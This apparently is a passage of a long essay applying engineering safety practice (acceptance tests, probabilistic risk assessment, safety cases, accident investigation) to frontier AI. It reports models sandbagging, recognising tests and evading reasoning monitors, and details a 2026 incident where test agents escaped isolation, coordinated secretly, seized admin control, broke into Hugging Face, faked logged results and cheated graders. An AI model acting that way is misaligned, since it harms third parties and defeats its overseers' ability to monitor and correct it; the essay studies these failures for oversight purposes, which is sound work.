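In terms of load and capacity, the load had increased while one safeguard, the model's own restraint, had weakened. No capability threshold would have caught this, because Astra had already crossed the highest one in cybersecurity. A behavioural test stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of the result, which is better evidence that it takes its tests seriously than any statement in a framework. It confirmed the decision in November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which also says that OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

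In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jasper Jackson (2026), an editor at the newsletter Transformer, says the decision was probably right but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Aviation practice supports his argument. Boeing bent the 777's wings itself, but the rules had set the 150 per cent requirement before Boeing began, and the regulator had to approve the result. OpenAI chose the tests for GPT-6.1, set the pass mark and judged the outcome. It could lower the pass mark another time, and outsiders might not notice.

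GPT-6.1's successor shows why a published pass mark would help. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Mowshowitz quotes its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI reports there that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. That is close to one of the faults that held back GPT-6.1. The fault may well be milder in GPT-6.2, and a company can reasonably accept a small decline in one area. But without a published pass mark, people outside OpenAI can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet or was held to a lower one.

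OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Engineers who run an acceptance test assume that the product will behave in service as it did in the test. A wing can't detect a test and change its behaviour in response. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results overstate the capacity, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

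### Putting probabilities on the chain

Nuclear engineers faced a related problem, since they could not melt down reactors to find out how often it would happen. They developed probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of events, estimates the probability of each, and combines them. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turn this into a procedure for AI systems with three main parts:

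- Assessors look for hazards systematically, by working through aspects of the system such as its abilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. This should stop them from considering only the dangers they already had in mind.
- They trace the chain of causes in both directions, forward from a feature of the system to possible harm and back from a harm to what could produce it.
- They estimate likelihood and severity in bands, and record the evidence and reasoning behind each estimate. A workbook takes them through the steps.

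An invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose that 1,000 serious attackers a year try to get a model to build a cyberattack. The model fails to refuse 8.5 per cent of them, which is Astra's rate on OpenAI's test. The classifiers miss one in 20 of those, one in ten of the resulting attacks would work, and defenders fail to stop one in five of these in time. The expected number of successful attacks is

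1,000 × 0.085 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.085 a year

or about one every 12 years.

One objection to this calculation is that four of the five inputs are guesses. Only the 8.5 per cent was measured, and that measurement used a developer's own set of tricks, which may be easier or harder than those of real attackers. If each of the four guesses could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the result could be anywhere from about one attack in 950 years to seven a year. The result still looks precise, and a company could quote it as if somebody had measured it.

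But developers are already guessing. When OpenAI decides that safeguards sufficiently minimise a risk, it must be relying on some view of how often attackers will try and how often they will succeed. Writing the guesses down lets other people dispute them one at a time, and giving ranges instead of single figures makes the uncertainty harder to hide. Some conclusions also hold even if the guesses are wrong. In the example, halving the classifiers' misses halves the number of successful attacks, whatever the other figures are.

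The history of nuclear power gives this reply some support. The first full assessment of American reactors, in 1975, also relied on thin data, and a review three years later found that it greatly understated its uncertainty but still recommended the method. The 1975 study's estimate of total risk was unreliable, but it identified the important hazards fairly well. It drew attention to small leaks and operator error, which most people had considered less important than a large pipe break, and both were central to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

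AI developers start from a weaker position than the reactor engineers did. Pumps and valves had failure records from other industries, and their failures didn't come from deliberate attempts to find a way around the defences. The links in an AI chain may also fail together. In the example, a trick that gets past the model's refusals may have been written to get past the classifiers too. If the classifiers miss half of the requests that reach them instead of one in 20, the expected number of attacks rises tenfold, to 0.85 a year. A developer can measure the share they miss by running the successful tricks through the classifiers, without guessing how many attackers there are.

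## Safety cases for frontier models

A developer who has estimated every link in a chain of events like this one still has to persuade someone that the risk is acceptable. Several British industries do this with a safety case, the kind of structured argument that makers of driverless cars need in order to meet UL 4600. Since 2024 researchers have been working out what a safety case for a frontier model would contain, and in September 2026 OpenAI adopted safety cases as a goal for its training runs.

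### Where safety cases come from

After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament set up a licensing system for commercial nuclear plants, and operators had to justify their designs to an inspectorate. From 1984, chemical plants with large stocks of dangerous substances had to submit written safety reports. The offshore oil industry followed after its worst disaster, in July 1988, when gas leaked and exploded on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that detailed rules about equipment were not enough, and that each operator should also have to show that it had found and controlled the major hazards on its own platform. Regulations of 1992 made this a legal duty, and the Ministry of Defence came to expect the same from suppliers of military equipment.

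Under the 1852 steamboat Act, Congress set the pressure limit and inspectors checked that owners kept to it. With a safety case, the operator has to say what could go wrong and why its precautions are enough. This suits new technology because the regulator doesn't need to know the right rule in advance, though it must be able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

A safety case starts with a top claim, for example that a platform is acceptably safe with 200 people on board. Engineers split this into sub-claims, and split those again, until each is small enough for evidence to support directly. One sub-claim might be that everyone can leave within 15 minutes, and the evidence might be a drill that took 12. The engineers then have to explain why the drill is a good guide to a real fire. If it took place in daylight with every stairway clear, it probably isn't. They often draw the case as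 a tree, which makes unsupported claims easier to see.

### An example for an AI model

Suppose a developer wants to release a fairly weak model and is worried about attacks on hospitals. The top claim of its safety case is that the model cannot give serious help to someone with ordinary programming skills who wants to shut down a hospital's computers. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument and list what the developer has to establish. The UK AI Security Institute helped write a template for such arguments about cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The example below follows the same pattern, with invented evidence.

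| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the main ways the model could help | Security experts list three: carrying out the attack, writing the software, and coaching the attacker | An attacker thinks of a fourth |
| A model that fails the test tasks could not help in any of these ways | The practice networks are easier to attack than a real hospital's, and a trial with volunteers covers coaching | The model is useful for a step that no task includes |
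| The model fails the tasks | It breaks into none of 60 practice networks, and barely helps the volunteers | There were too few trials |
| The tests drew out its full ability | Testers gave it good tools, many attempts and extra training on worked solutions | Someone builds better tools, or the model held back |
| It will stay this weak while people are using it | The developer repeats the tests after every update | Users connect it to something new between tests |

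By the 3/*n* rule, 60 clean trials show with 95 per cent confidence that the model would break into fewer than one network in 20, if real networks resemble the practice ones. The volunteers provide weaker evidence. Suppose 5 out of 50 complete a simulated attack with the model's help, compared with 4 out of 50 who have only a search engine. The difference is 2 percentage points, and its standard error is

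√(0.10 × 0.90/50 + 0.08 × 0.92/50) ≈ 0.057

so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −9 to +13 points. The developer could truthfully report no significant difference. But the trial can't rule out that the model more than doubles an attacker's chances, and a careful reviewer would ask for more volunteers.

The fourth sub-claim, about full ability, is usually the hardest to support. Clymer and colleagues want the argument to hold even if someone published the model with every restriction removed, so the developer can't treat a refusal, or a failure that better tools would have prevented, as evidence that the model lacks an ability. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways of improving a finished model cheaply, such as giving it tools or a better method of prompting. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A developer therefore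 needs a safety margin between the test results and the level of ability that worries her.

The model might also hide what it can do. Extra training is a fairly good way to reveal hidden abilities. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then trained them further on a few good solutions without the password. This often restored the whole hidden ability. But those models were not trying to resist the extra training, and the method requires someone who can supply good solutions.

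Developers were listing threats and running tests before anyone proposed a template for safety cases, but they mostly did not state the reasoning that connected the two. Writing that reasoning down lets an outsider accept the test results and still reject the conclusion, for example because the practice networks used in the tests were nothing like a hospital's network.

### Which arguments require an explanation of the model

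The inability argument needs only behavioural evidence, which makes it the natural starting point for a field without a theory. The developer doesn't have to know why the model fails, provided that it really does fail and the testers tried hard to make it succeed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) also sketches a case built on inability, with red lines similar to the capability thresholds in company frameworks.

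Clymer and colleagues describe three further kinds of argument for more capable models. A control argument relies on measures outside the model, which developers can test by observing behaviour. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the model could do serious harm but claims that it won't. An argument from deference would rely on the judgement of AI advisers, once they were more reliable than human experts. People would still have to establish first that the advisers were trustworthy.

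Behavioural evidence can support a claim of trustworthiness only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of what a developer could do without that assumption. They concern a model that may be capable of causing a catastrophe, where the developer can't rule out that it deliberately underperforms on tests or undermines monitoring. One sketch relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to look for signs of deception. In another, based on incentives, the developer would examine the training data and rewards and argue that nothing in them could have taught the model to sabotage its users. That argument requires a general account of how training shapes a model's goals, and nobody has a well-tested one.

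An inability argument, which claims that a model can't cause a given harm, requires the least understanding of the model, but developers lose this argument as their models improve. OpenAI can no longer make it about cyberattacks for Astra, which found and used unreported flaws in a browser during its tests. The developer of such a model has to argue from safeguards or from the model's good behaviour. The charge that AI development is a craft rather than engineering matters much more for an argument from good behaviour.

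### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, while its most capable models were paused, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement falls short of a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

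The technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit them. Under the guidelines, developers should also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise that reasoning. They should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which the training run has to stop. The guidelines do not cover the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

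Under OpenAI's proposed principles for frontier training, several senior managers would review the safety case for each run, and any of them could veto the run. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The executives in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This would add some of the personal responsibility that AI development has lacked, although the executives would risk a poor review, not the loss of a licence. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

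OpenAI committed to writing a framework that codifies these practices, and said it had begun to follow them. It resumed frontier training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). By November it was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. But no developer appears to have published a full safety case for a frontier model, so outsiders can't tell how good OpenAI's are.

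Other companies have published parts of a safety case. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented tests of stealth and of a model's awareness of its own situation, and explained how a model's poor results could support the claim that it is incapable of causing serious harm through scheming. The same year, Anthropic argued at length that the risk of sabotage by its own models was very low but not negligible. Both gave critics specific claims to dispute, but neither covered all the serious harms a model might cause.

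### Who would check the case

All the reviewers in OpenAI's guidelines work for OpenAI. Its internal safety advisory group may also review decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would extend the veto to the board and technical staff so that it does not rest with one level of management. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but he doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

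In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it describes as complementing its safety cases. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and a company called Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, another of the four, studies the insides of models during training. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to assess four claims, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

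- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers
- strong tests do not provoke it into subversion
- it has not attempted subversion during use inside the company
- its reasoning would give it away if it did

This is close to the upper part of a safety case. The claims also support one another to some extent, since a model that recognised the tests could pass them, but daily use might still expose it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised in September.

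Some evidence already suggests that outside reviewers find problems that developers miss. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported in October that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

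Such checks are rare in published research too. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations properly. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could still be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie also classified all the papers himself, though he plans a larger study with a second person.

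### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Leveson, who compared software with boilers, is also a leading critic of safety cases. In a 2011 paper on their use in certification, she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and read ambiguous evidence in its favour. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases work. The British offshore record doesn't settle whether they do. No later accident there has been on the scale of Piper Alpha, but such disasters were rare before 1988 as well.

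She had a strong example in the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe in a bay next to one of the tanks. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years, and it should have exposed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. They had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise, and the manufacturer had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open. He thought the whole system had encouraged "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

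AI companies risk the same failure, because they are in a hurry and usually want to release the model. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its models, left in 2026 and criticised the company's culture. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes him as saying that OpenAI "springs from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks necessary. If he is right, requiring longer documents could make things worse by taking time from people who would otherwise be looking for faults.

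Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the people who operate the equipment write them, and calling them "risk cases" to change the writers' attitude. Clymer and colleagues use the same name for a different remedy, in which somebody writes an opposing argument that the system is too dangerous and the decision-maker reads both. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents, in which staff describe beforehand how a run might go wrong. These remedies address Leveson's objection only if the critics have time, access and no reason to fear for their jobs. But the bias she describes also affects a company that decides informally that its model is safe, and then critics have no written argument to challenge.

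### How much confidence a case deserves

The hospital example has five sub-claims, and the top claim depends on all of them. Suppose the developer is 95 per cent confident in each. If the possible errors are independent, her confidence in the whole argument should be

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

and if they are not, it could be as low as 0.75, since five separate 5 per cent chances of error can add up to 25 per cent. To be at least 99 per cent confident in the top claim without assuming independence, she would need 99.8 per cent for every sub-claim. For the claim that experts have thought of all the main threats, nobody could honestly defend such a figure.

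In 2025 Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify their confidence in an inability argument about cyber misuse. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that involves looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. They found quantifying confidence difficult, but the attempt improved the argument. They also had language models play a panel of experts who give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but similar models may well share the same mistakes.

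Navaie thinks AI safety should not copy aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, because AI developers lack past failure rates and well-defined failure modes, and their systems keep changing. He would instead require stronger evidence where the possible harm is graver or harder to reverse. This approach is sensible, but it gives reviewers no set threshold for approval, so two reviewers could reach opposite decisions about the same case.

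Specialists in older kinds of safety assurance also doubt the foundations of frontier safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want to rebuild these cases on the methods of established industries, and they work through an example on weapons and deceptive models. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, is less sure that those methods will transfer. An assurance engineer begins by drawing a boundary around the system and stating its operating domain, and usually considers harm from intended use rather than from an adversary. That boundary is hard to draw for an agent that can write programs, hire contractors or start copies of itself. Long argues that applying the usual steps to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems, and that researchers in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents and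 goals are) are working on the same ones.

Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system, but thinks structured evidence is still worth having. Clinical trials can't test a drug on every kind of patient, but they have made claims about drugs more reliable and easier to challenge. This comparison supports using safety cases to expose weak reasoning, but gives less support to treating a completed case as permission to proceed. A bad drug harms the people who take it and doctors can withdraw it, whereas a frontier model might also harm people who don't use it and be hard to withdraw.

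### Tests that a model may recognise

Robinson also warned that the newest models may recognise when someone is testing their alignment, score well, and behave quite differently in use. By 2025, models had some ability to tell tests from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models transcripts from both. Given one of each, the best model rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

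Such recognition weakens claims of trustworthiness most. Extra training can often draw out a hidden skill, but it can't reveal how a model would have chosen to behave, because it changes the behaviour the tester wanted to observe. Navaie adds that a pass may be evidence of deception. That is possible, but a reviewer who took every pass as a bad sign would learn nothing from a test. She needs evidence that would look different for an honest model and a deceptive one.

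Interpretability can provide a little of this. While testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal patterns associated with noticing a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved moderately more often, so the ordinary test results had been somewhat too favourable. Researchers can run such an experiment if they can find and alter a relevant pattern, even without a full explanation of the model, but they can't be sure they have found all the relevant patterns.

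Developers can also compare tests with real use, and OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists a study of the differences between the two. Records of real use are valuable only if somebody would notice misbehaviour in them. If *n* sessions produce no alarms and the monitors catch a share *d* of bad sessions, the 3/*n* rule becomes

3/(*n* × *d*)

With a million sessions and monitors that catch half of the misbehaviour, the true rate is below about 6 in a million. If the monitors catch only one case in a hundred, the rate could be as high as 300 in a million. A developer can estimate *d*, the share of misbehaviour the monitors catch, by planting examples and counting how many they find, but planted examples may be easier to spot than misbehaviour a model is trying to hide.

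## Investigating the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

A developer can test its monitors by planting examples of misbehaviour, but it may learn more from an investigation of real misbehaviour that the monitors missed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. By the end of August, OpenAI and a small outside team had both published reports on the break-in. Failure analysis requires less prior understanding than the other engineering norms, so if AI developers can already practise any of these norms, they should be able to practise this one.

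### What aviation expects of an investigation

The obvious yardstick is Annex 13 to the 1944 convention on civil aviation, which ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation, keeps up to date. Its main demands are these:

- Each country's investigating authority is independent of the aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. The authority decides for itself how far an investigation goes.
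- The only aim is to prevent accidents. Courts and regulators deal with blame separately.
- The country where the accident happened protects the evidence, and investigators have unrestricted access to it without delay.
- If an accident attracts a lot of attention, the authority should publish the established facts within 30 days.
- Investigators recommend changes where appropriate. Since 2018, monitoring progress on the recommendations has been a full standard, where previously it was only advice.

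ICAO defines a contributing factor as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, so one accident can have many. Naming a factor does not imply that anyone was at fault. The annex also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings outside the investigation, because people may stop talking to investigators if a court could use their words against them.

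Countries do not always follow these rules. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* reports that ICAO decided to update them after recent accidents involving suspected unlawful interference raised doubts about whether investigators were free to finish their work.

### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) applied much the same principles to a partly learned system after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The board is an independent agency that does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in damages suits. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's logs, video of the road and of the test driver, the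 driver's phone records, and an inspection of the brakes and tyres.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. Hard braking from 45 mph takes about 30 metres on a dry road, so the car had ample room to stop. But the software classified a collision as imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could reduce the impact but not prevent it. Uber left that braking to the test driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone.

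The board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but many of its 19 findings concern Uber. The company had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it, and had cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one. It had a camera on the driver but rarely checked the footage. Fortune (2019) adds that the unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. The board also criticised Arizona for approving such tests without a proper safety review.

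None of these findings depended on explaining why the software classified a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle. Uber did need to improve the software, and it told the board that its revised version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But a second driver or Volvo's automatic braking would have made the death less likely, whatever was wrong with the classifier.

The NTSB made six recommendations to four bodies. It asked NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, to make developers' safety self-assessments mandatory instead of voluntary, and to evaluate them. In December 2019 the NTSB (2019) requested an answer within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied after 86. The NTSB cannot force anyone to carry out its recommendations, but it publishes them and the regulator has to answer in writing.

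### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, none of which was supposed to reach the internet or communicate with the others. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the break-in ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

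The trouble had begun two months earlier, as OpenAI describes in its technical report:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service that supplies software |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an internal team sees some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | An alert leads on-call staff to the agents' message board and the test behind it. They advise that the test need not stop |
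| 4–6 July | The agents' activity brings the service down. OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of it, rebuilds it and closes the gaps it knows about |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and within about a day agents are back on the internet and have a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in. OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's own data is affected |
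| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It tells Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st |

The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it explored what it could do.

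### What each team could see

OpenAI had its own logs, staff and training records, and the security company CrowdStrike checked its main findings. The outside team, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spoke to nine researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

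OpenAI limited the three outside investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from those days. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how good the safeguards were, and how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, although the investigators state that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

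They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, more than three people could read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. The team caught it making mistakes and describing agents' conduct too charitably, and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

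The two reports largely agree that agents started looking for a way out because some of the tasks were impossible and the agents kept trying. OpenAI describes a rare combination of these two factors and messages from other agents. It also found that training had rewarded agents for cheating. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the program was stored, copied it, and got full credit. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more frequent during one of the runs that produced the research model. Wijk and colleagues, who could not look at training, put more weight on the number of agents and how much time some of them had.

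OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks at Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly after clues about how the automatic grader worked. Agents had already worked out the answers they needed to submit, but they wrote in their reasoning that the grader would check how they got those answers. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. The disagreement affects the remedy, because keeping solutions off the internet would not stop agents that want to know how they will be graded.

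The two reports also differ about the evidence, and the difference is unresolved. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which agents had faked some of the recorded commands or results. All the cases they found were small experiments. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one the team received. The team could not ask OpenAI about this because it had not seen OpenAI's report before both were published.

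Some questions remained open in August. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the outsiders do not know why. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The most important gap for prevention is probably the reasoning behind the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the missed warnings, but OpenAI records the advice without giving the reasons for it. The company says it is reviewing that side of its response separately.

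### The pauses and a second escape

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the work it knew of that used models from the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model itself and of models derived from it. In its plan of action, OpenAI promised tighter isolation and automatic monitoring of the agents' reasoning wherever a model has access to tools. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff should have stopped the test on 27 June, because the alert was genuine.

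OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run again got past the network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training of its most capable models, as well as testing them and using them with tools. It published its call for safety cases during this pause and resumed training on 1 October.

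The September escape came 25 days after OpenAI published its plan. The planned measures were evidently not yet sufficient, but the escape does not prove they were wrong, because OpenAI had described much of the plan as work in progress. OpenAI did notice this escape sooner, and reported it publicly within about five days. In July, its agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led to their discovery.

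### The process against the yardstick

| Annex 13 | Uber crash | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent authority that sets its own scope | Met | Not met: OpenAI investigated itself and limited what the outsiders could examine |
| Causes, not blame | Met | Mostly met: neither report blames individual staff, but OpenAI was explaining its own conduct |
| Evidence protected, with full access | Largely met | Partly met: OpenAI kept many records, but outsiders had to ask for data |
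| Facts published within 30 days | Missed: the first report took about two months | Partly met: OpenAI confirmed its role within days, and the full reports took about six weeks |
| Recommendations, with follow-up | Six recommendations, with a public reply from the federal regulator | OpenAI set its own tasks, and no outside body had the power to check them |

OpenAI did best on speed. The NTSB's final report took 20 months, and in that time a frontier developer would have replaced its models more than once. An AI investigator would probably have to publish in stages. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR suggested this approach. Narrow first inquiries would give the public the basic facts, and a full inquiry, covering training and the planned remedies, could take weeks or months.

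The lack of independence is more serious. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues disclose that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again influenced their judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator does not have to worry about being invited back. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted OpenAI to grant the access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has. Failing that, the commenter thought the law should compel such inquiries after sufficiently severe incidents.

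The agents could also have altered the evidence of their own conduct, a problem aviation investigators rarely face. By 19 July, agents had administrator control over part of OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI copied the message board for the outsiders the next day. Wijk and colleagues think tampering was unlikely, partly because every attempt they saw had failed. Still, a developer whose agents might alter such records should keep a copy somewhere the agents cannot reach.

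### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson, the critic of safety cases, has a theory of accidents that fits this one fairly well. Investigators traditionally look for a chain of failures that ends in a broken part or a human error. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, and argues that complex systems can have accidents even when every part works as designed, because nobody enforced the limits that keep the whole system safe.

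A controller can be a driver, a manager, a regulator or a computer program. It gives instructions, receives feedback on the results, and works from some picture of what it controls. Control can go wrong in four ways: the controller does not act when it should, takes an unsafe action, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or carries on too long. Investigators who use Leveson's method diagram the whole control structure, from the machine up to the legislature. At each level they establish which limit the controller should have enforced, what information it had, and why its decision seemed reasonable at the time.

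The Uber inquiry fits this pattern. The company was supposed to make sure somebody was watching the road. It had feedback from the video of the driver but hardly used it.

At OpenAI, the limit was that agents under test must not reach the internet or one another. On 27 June, the on-call staff had feedback that agents were breaking this limit, but they did not stop the test. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not appreciate that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered, so information that some staff had was not reaching them. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after closing the gaps it knew about, but without good evidence that the agents could not find others. An investigator can identify all these faults and recommend changes without understanding the network's weights.

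Several other causes lay in the design of the test. OpenAI had never seen any model produce a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. Compared with one of the other 700 tasks, an unsolved task was therefore

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to join the board. Removing the broken tasks would probably have prevented much of the trouble, although it is not always easy to tell which ones are broken. ExploitGym's own authors estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be attacked in the intended way.

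OpenAI later tested its models with the tools and standing instructions that its products use, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary. If they hold, OpenAI could perhaps have kept instructions to stay within bounds while switching off the filters that block cyber work.

The set-up only partly explains the attack. The task instructions allowed agents to attack only one target by one specified route. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, but attacked it anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. At least one agent declined because it judged the activity malicious, so the situation did not force agents to join. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was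 as much a failure of alignment as of security.

Leveson would probably answer that training is a control loop too. OpenAI controls a model's behaviour through rewards, and it rewarded some of the conduct it later had to contain. It lacked the feedback to notice this at the time and found the pattern only when it reviewed old transcripts. This is a good answer, and it means that the model's behaviour counts partly as an organisational cause. OpenAI could fix those rewards without a theory of the network.

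Her approach is less helpful for deciding whether the repair has worked. Unlike a boiler, these agents can look for gaps in the rules, and they found a new way out within about a day of the restart. The isolation they need depends on how capable they are and how hard they will try to get out. If OpenAI penalises cheating in training and then sees less of it, the agents may have stopped cheating or become better at hiding it. To tell which, OpenAI would need to know more about the model than an organisational inquiry can reveal.

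### When developers have to report

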